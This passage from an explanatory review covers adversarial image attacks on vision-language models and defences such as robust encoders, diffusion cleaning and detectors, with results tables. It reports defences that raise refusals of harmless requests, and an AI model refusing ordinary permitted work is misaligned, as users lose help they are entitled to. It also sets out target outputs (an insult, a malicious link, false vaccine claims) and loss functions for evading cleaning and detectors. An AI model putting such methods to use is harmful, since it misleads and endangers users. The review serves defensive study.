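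McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks with innocent questions. In one, they asked for the colour, shape or texture of an object, stated the right answer in the prompt up to five times, and told the model to trust the text over the picture. An honest user could not do this, because they would not know the answer. Even with this help, the attacker needed only about seven search steps at 16/255 to get the wrong answer from ordinary LLaVA-1.5, compared with about six without it. For FARE, the number rose from 19 to 27.

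In another test, the user asked for a description of a photograph of baseball players, and the attacker wanted the model to add "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore." Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 produced the insult even when the prompt told it to ignore text in the picture. FARE did not produce it within 300 steps. This is a rare test of an innocent request with an abusive target, although the insult appeared in plain letters in the photograph, so a user would have seen it.

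Relying on longer reasoning also has risks. Zaremba and colleagues found prompts that made the smaller o1 model reason less, which made it easier to attack. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning helps small open models too, but that longer reasoning makes them less robust if the intermediate steps are exposed.

### Innocent requests refused

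A model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak, so a remedy's success rate means little unless we also know how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Only Zou and colleagues published clear figures for this, and only for text models, using 500 harmless requests from real conversations. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% in a Mistral model and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama 3. A Mistral model trained on manipulated text refused 10.6% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

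Weng and colleagues measured how often their method caused false alarms on harmless questions about pictures, but they used the results to choose a training setting, not to compare the finished models. Zhang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. All three teams used LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 ordinary questions about pictures, which gives a rough idea of how much the training worsens answers to such questions.

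| Remedy | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.5 | 54.4 |
| Adversary-Aware DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.5 | 48.2 |
| Circuit breakers | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| DAVSP | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.8 | 63.6 |
| DAVSP | Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.0 | 75.2 |

A score can fall because the model refuses more or because its answers get worse, and these figures don't show which happened. Weng and colleagues suggest that their model had become more conservative. If so, honest users get less help because of a defense against an attack they would never carry out. For DAVSP, the border probably didn't cause the drop, because the written instruction alone lowered the scores to 63.6 and 73.6.

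Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the lost usefulness by adding the border only when the model classified its own first answer as unsafe. This is sensible against jailbreaks, but a model that mistakes one pill for another will usually classify its answer as safe, so the border would not be added.

Longer reasoning seems to be the remedy that least harms answers about ordinary pictures, since it usually improves them. Its main drawback is the extra computing time, although neither image study reports how often it led to refusals.

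### Why a false sentence still gets through

Even if Adversary-Aware DPO stopped every image from making the model comply with a harmful request, a manipulated photograph could still make the model misidentify a pill as a vitamin when a user asks what it is. Training lowered the probability of the rejected answers, which were harmful replies to harmful requests. "This is a vitamin" was not among them, so the training did not penalize that answer.

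Adding this sentence to the rejected answers would not help, because it is the correct answer for other photographs. Circuit breakers have the same limitation, because they need text that is harmful in itself. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not stop an attack that merely changes the label of a picture, since no label is inherently harmful. They also left requests for financial advice and legal opinions out of their image test, because the harm there comes from inaccurate answers.

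Honest users need models that have had Mądry and colleagues' worst-case training on innocent questions about pictures, paired with their correct answers. This training doesn't require a list of false answers. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question keeps a probability of at least 0.9 under the worst change to the picture, all other answers together have a probability of at most 0.1, whatever the attacker wanted. The calculation is less simple for captions, because many different sentences are correct.

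The developer's reply to premise 6 is therefore half right. Models can learn to resist manipulated images by training on them, but so far safety researchers have mostly paired those images with the wrong requests. One model that McDonald and colleagues tested, a version of LLaVA called Delta2, did have training close to what honest users need, with manipulated images in both its encoder training and its ordinary instruction training. When they asked it about colours, shapes and textures, no attack at 16/255 succeeded within 100 steps, even without the right answer in the prompt. But 100 steps is a short search, and Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack on OpenFlamingo needed far more steps to succeed reliably.

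## Making the vision part of the model robust, or cleaning the image

Developers can partly protect honest users by working on the image alone, which requires no list of questions, answers or harms. They can retrain the vision encoder so that small changes to the pixels barely affect its output. They can also clean each image before the encoder receives it, or try to detect manipulated images and reject them.

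### An encoder that ignores small changes

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained the encoder. Their method, FARE, relies on the fact that LLaVA's language model receives a picture only through the encoder's output. Let φ_org be the original CLIP encoder and φ a copy under training. A user who submits a manipulated photograph x′ should get the answer that the ordinary model gives for the original x. This is certain to happen if

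φ(x′) = φ_org(x)

because the language model then receives exactly the same vectors, whatever the question. FARE therefore adjusts the copy to minimise

L(x) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ_org(x)‖²

where the maximum runs over all x′ with no pixel value more than ε from x. The unaltered photograph is itself one of the permitted x′, so a low L(x) also keeps the new encoder close to the old one on clean pictures. It follows that the new encoder's outputs for the original and any manipulated version differ by at most 2√L(x). Nothing in the formula refers to a question, an answer or a kind of harm.

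An older method, TeCoA, also trains the encoder on worst-case images, but it uses labels. For a photograph with the label y, it minimises the worst value of

−log [ exp(cos(φ(x′), ψ(t_y))) / Σ exp(cos(φ(x′), ψ(t_k))) ], summed over all labels k

Here ψ is CLIP's text encoder and t_k is a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", with labels taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of labels can distort the encoder's output for everything else. They also note that the cosine depends only on a vector's direction, so the training can change the vector's length freely, although LLaVA's language model receives the full vector. FARE avoids both problems by comparing whole vectors. The difference between FARE and TeCoA is large on pictures outside ImageNet's categories. With both trained at ε = 4/255, FARE identified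 63.8% of car models correctly and TeCoA 37.9%, compared with 77.9% for ordinary CLIP.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues were pessimistic about robust training for multimodal models. They thought it would take too much compute, noted that most methods need a fixed set of classes, and pointed out that a jailbreaker doesn't have to keep the change to an image small. FARE addresses the first two objections. It needs no classes, takes about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training, and lets developers swap the encoder without retraining the language model. The third objection matters less for honest users, because a third party has to hide the change from them.

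### Six sentences and 25 photographs

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and tried to make the model produce six specific sentences by altering photographs, using 25 photographs for each sentence. The sentences included a link, a command to send an email, false claims about vaccines, advice to sell stocks, and "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore". An attempt counted as a success only if the answer contained the exact sentence. Each search for an effective alteration ran for 10,000 steps because 500-step searches had succeeded much less often. The table also gives the models' caption scores on unaltered COCO pictures and their accuracy on questions about text in unaltered pictures.

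| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack success, 2/255 | Attack success, 4/255 | Caption score | Accuracy on text in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 100% | 115.5 | 37.1% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% | 98.4 | 24.1% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% | 109.9 | 31.9% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 88.3 | 20.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 102.4 | 27.6% |

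With the ordinary encoder, LLaVA produced the insult on all 25 photographs even at 2/255, a change that nobody would notice. An innocent request and an ordinary-looking photograph were therefore enough to produce abuse. The toxicity experiments of 2023 had not tested this combination, because they used either images made from noise or text that invited abuse. However, the insult is mild and LLaVA-1.5 had only light safety training, so this is a weak test of whether safety training teaches a model to withhold abuse.

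FARE stopped the insult, the link and the false claims equally well, which no refusal rule could do. But the researchers' claim that stealthy attacks by third parties are "no longer possible" is too strong. Even if 2% of attacks succeeded, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 150 attempts. The test also counted an attack as successful only if the model produced an exact sentence, and an attacker may be satisfied with any wrong answer. In untargeted attacks at 4/255, the caption score of the FARE model trained at 4/255 fell from 102.4 to 40.9, and its accuracy on general questions about pictures fell from 68.3% to 30.5%. The ordinary model did far worse, falling to 3.1 and 0%, but FARE still leaves a serious weakness. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, an attacker who can make the answer wrong can also choose which answer the user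 gets.

Robust encoders also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The score on text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, which is probably the most worrying drop for honest users, who often ask about labels and documents. In a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't there, the score fell from 84.5 to 76.3. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust versions of CLIP do worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests of natural variation in pictures.

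A rough calculation shows how much these mistakes matter. On general questions, the ordinary model is right 74.5% of the time with clean pictures and never right under attack. For the FARE model the figures are 68.3% and 30.5%. If a share m of all pictures were manipulated, the two would do equally well when

74.5 · (1 − m) = 68.3 · (1 − m) + 30.5 · m

which gives m ≈ 17%. Surely far fewer pictures are manipulated, so a developer who only counts right answers should keep the ordinary encoder. The case for FARE is that an attacker chooses which error the user gets, and a link to a thief's website does more damage than a miscounted chair.

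### Robustness without refusal

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran the 2023 jailbreak by Qi and colleagues, which optimises one image to make insults more likely. They paired the image with 40 harmful requests and counted how many succeeded. This test used the robust encoders trained at 4/255.

| Change to the image | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
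| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With a clean image, the FARE model complied with 13 harmful requests and the ordinary model with 12, so the new encoder had not made the model better at refusing. This is to be expected, because the researchers did not change the language model and FARE's training does not involve telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the FARE model was less affected by manipulation. At 64/255, the ordinary model complied with 24 more requests than it had with a clean image, and the FARE model with 10 more. At 16/255, four times the limit used in FARE's training, the increases were 12 for the ordinary model and 2 for the FARE model.

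A model can also become better at refusing without becoming more robust, the reverse of what happened with the FARE model. When Zou and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT a written safety instruction, it complied with few harmful requests about clean pictures but with nearly all of them when the pictures were manipulated. A developer therefore can't infer one property from a test of the other.

The jailbreak test used only 40 requests, so it could have missed a moderate difference in refusals. Schlarmann and colleagues also warn that the test may overestimate robustness because stronger attacks may exist. A stronger attack would raise the figures in the lower rows of the table but leave the first row unchanged, so it could not show that FARE had improved refusals.

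### Robust encoders in 2026

FARE keeps its encoder close to the original CLIP so that developers can swap one for the other. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that this closeness limits how robust the encoder can become. They took encoders that other researchers had trained on manipulated images from the start, using a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, and trained LLaVA around them in the usual way. They also retrained FARE for larger pictures, so its scores differ slightly from those above. The "strong attack" in the table is an untargeted search at 8/255 that uses several correct captions or answers and retries the pictures on which it first failed.

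| Encoder | Caption score, clean | Caption score, strong attack | Text in pictures, clean | Text in pictures, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Web-trained, same size as CLIP | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| Web-trained, larger | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

The larger encoder almost eliminates the loss of performance on ordinary pictures. The encoder of CLIP's size also does much better than FARE, so size is not the main reason for the improvement. A smaller robust encoder trained only on ImageNet labels did badly both with and without an attack, which suggests that the captions matter. On general questions, the break-even share of manipulated pictures falls from 17% to about 8% for the encoder of CLIP's size, although the two figures come from attacks of different strengths.

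Targeted attacks show the same difference. Malik and colleagues tried three target sentences on 25 photographs, again with 10,000 search steps. FARE protected the model well at 4/255, but most attacks on it succeeded at 8/255. The web-trained encoder suppressed the attacks at both limits. It also greatly reduced the model's toxic output under jailbreak attacks, although it was not trained on jailbreaks.

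Improving FARE-like methods has brought smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that its method beats FARE at 8/255 by only 1.8 points in average caption score and 1.4 points in accuracy.

Malik and colleagues also tried worst-case training on the rest of LLaVA with ordinary questions and correct answers, while keeping the encoder frozen. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under strong attack was zero. With the robust encoder, the same training raised accuracy under strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 51.9% to 49.4%.

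This seems to conflict with the results of Weng and colleagues, who taught LLaVA to refuse harmful requests despite manipulated images. The likely explanation is that a model can refuse based on the request alone, even if the encoder's output is misleading. But to describe an image, the model needs information that an ordinary encoder loses under attack, and training the later parts of the model can't restore it.

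Schlarmann and colleagues expect FARE to work on newer models too, including those whose developers train the encoder along with the rest of the model. FARE is harder to apply to models without an encoder, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The language model itself interprets the pixels in these models, so developers would probably have to make the whole model robust, which would be much more expensive.

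### Cleaning the image

A developer who doesn't want to retrain anything can try to remove the manipulation first. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, to remove it. The noisy image is

√α · x′ + √(1 − α) · η

where η is the noise and α sets how much of the image remains. The hope is that the noise drowns the attacker's pattern and that the diffusion model restores the picture but not the pattern. Qi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion and three noise levels, with √(1 − α) equal to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations from MiniGPT-4, which was 34.8% with a clean photograph.

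| Limit on the manipulation | Not cleaned | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| None | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

At the 64/255 limit, cleaning lowered toxicity from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, which is close to the rate for the clean photograph. It helped much less at 16/255, where the lightest noise removed only 20% of the rise caused by the manipulation and the heaviest removed only 29%. Qi and colleagues conclude that all three noise levels work, but this overstates the benefit for the smallest change, which is the most relevant one for honest users. The pattern is also odd, since noise should disrupt a small change more easily than a large one. It may be due to chance, because there was only one image for each limit.

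Cleaning can also damage the picture. At the highest noise level, the image keeps 66% of its contrast and has noise of strength 0.75 added, and the diffusion model generates much of the fine detail rather than recovering it. This hardly matters in a photo of a panda, but in a photo of a medicine box it could change the name or the dose.

Later methods therefore try to use less noise. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find the least noise each picture needs. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* combines light cleaning with a model whose safety training makes it tolerate noise.

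Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to images, without using a diffusion model to remove it, raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. As they added noise, the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for a manipulated picture and the original rose from 0.53 to 0.71, while outputs for clean pictures changed much less. This suggests that the manipulation depends on a precise arrangement of pixel values, which noise disrupts. Warning the model in the prompt that the image might be manipulated helped only slightly.

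Jia and colleagues tested simpler cleaning methods against the attack that transfers to commercial models and makes them give false descriptions. They cleaned the images before submitting them to six models. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases on their 100 pairs of pictures.

| Cleaning method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Reducing each colour to 16 levels | 77.8% |
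| Smoothing by total-variation minimisation | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a neural network | 61.8% |
| Median filter over blocks of three by three pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a neural network | 58.7% |

Even the best method left more than half of the attacks working. The manipulation was fairly large, at 16/255, which helps explain the weak result for reduced colour levels. With 16 levels, neighbouring levels are 17/255 apart, so a change of 16/255 usually still moves a pixel to a different level after rounding. Rounding would remove a change of 4/255 for about three-quarters of pixel values. The median filter did nearly as well as the best neural network, so a more elaborate method is not necessarily much better.

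### Attackers who know about the defence

Qi and colleagues built their images for MiniGPT-4 without any cleaning and then added DiffPure. This tests whether an image made for one system also works on another. An attacker who expects cleaning would include it in the search and look for the image that minimises the average, over many random draws of the noise η, of

−log p(y | q, C(x′, η))

where C is the cleaning step, q the question and y the answer the attacker wants. If such an image exists, the original test could easily have missed it. Developers can't count on attackers' ignorance either, because many cleaning methods are public and an attacker can try out images on a private account. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that DiffPure might fail against an attack designed for it.

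Diffusion cleaning is difficult to test properly because, as *DiffAttack* (2023) explains, it passes an image through a network many times, so the gradient has to go back through a very long calculation. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, the calculation needs a lot of memory, and the result changes with each draw of noise. To save memory, *DiffAttack* works through the calculation in segments. It also adds a loss at intermediate steps, which pushes the diffusion model toward a poor reconstruction and gives the attack a usable gradient earlier. In tests on image classifiers, a moderate amount of diffusion resisted this attack better than a small or large amount, so adding more noise doesn't always make the defense stronger.

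An attacker's search for an image that defeats the defence may fail only because the gradient guiding the search was poor. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) criticises earlier tests for this reason. Many used a shortcut that ignores the gradient of the cleaning step, and others used a full gradient whose accuracy depended on a numerical approximation.

Researchers have since extended these attacks to vision-language models. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) cites PureProof, which attacks Qwen3-VL-8B and other models protected by DiffPure. It also cites work that attributes most of the protection from diffusion cleaning to its randomness. If that is right, the cleaning mainly makes the manipulation's effect unpredictable rather than removing it, and an attacker can search for an image that works on most random draws.

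Malik and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their noise and averaged the search over many noisy copies. The noise still helped a great deal, but they acknowledge that it does not protect against an attacker who adapts fully to the defence, and they recommend it only where the attacker does not know about it. A robust encoder has the advantage that there is no separate cleaning step to work around, and the tests of FARE used gradients through the encoder itself.

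### Detecting manipulated images

A detector only has to recognise that something is wrong with an image so that the software can warn the user; it does not have to recover the original picture. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, food and vehicles. They condense the similarities into 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, and a small network turns these numbers into a score. They tested the detector on CLIP-type classifiers, not on chat models.

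They measure success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table compares ordinary attacks with attacks that also try to evade the detector, on two datasets of small images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ordinary | evading the detector | STL-10: ordinary | evading the detector |
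|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 98.9 | 82.4 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, which keeps the total change small | 99.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.9 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 84.1 |

The set-ups may not match exactly, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Four older types of detector did worse against evasive attacks, averaging between 65% and 75%. An AUC of about 80% is useful for research but poor for a service that handles millions of pictures. Even against an ordinary gradient attack, the detector wrongly flagged one clean picture in 20 at the setting where it caught 92.9% of manipulated images.

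*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) presents a detector that combines scores from several layers of CLIP. A second classifier checks each alarm and can cancel it. The detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images, while the best competing detector caught 95.56% and wrongly flagged 89.

Such an alarm is more useful when manipulated images are more common. If one picture in 1,000 is manipulated, 100,000 pictures produce about 100 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so 79% of alarms are correct. If only one in 100,000 is manipulated, there is one correct alarm for every 27 false ones. Warning the user would still be reasonable, since a false warning does little harm, but blocking the picture would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong. A detector might also flag photographs that their owners had altered to protect their privacy.

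All the detectors in this comparison faced the same images, made with a standard 40-step search, so the 99.97% does not measure resistance to an attacker who targets VoteAlign. Such an attacker would minimise

−log p(y | q, x′) + λ · D(x′)

where D is the detector's score and λ sets how much weight the search gives to evading it. Having to satisfy both terms within the same limit ε makes the attack harder, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results suggest that it often remains possible.

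### Protection in commercial models

These studies do not show whether commercial developers use robust encoders, image cleaning or detection. A developer that uses them might not say so, because an attacker who knows about a defence can search for a way around it.

Outside tests include the effect of any hidden protection, since the images pass through the developer's whole system. Jia and colleagues' images still misled the five newest models about two-thirds of the time, so any protection those models had was not enough against changes of 16/255. It may work better against smaller changes, or against attacks other than false descriptions.
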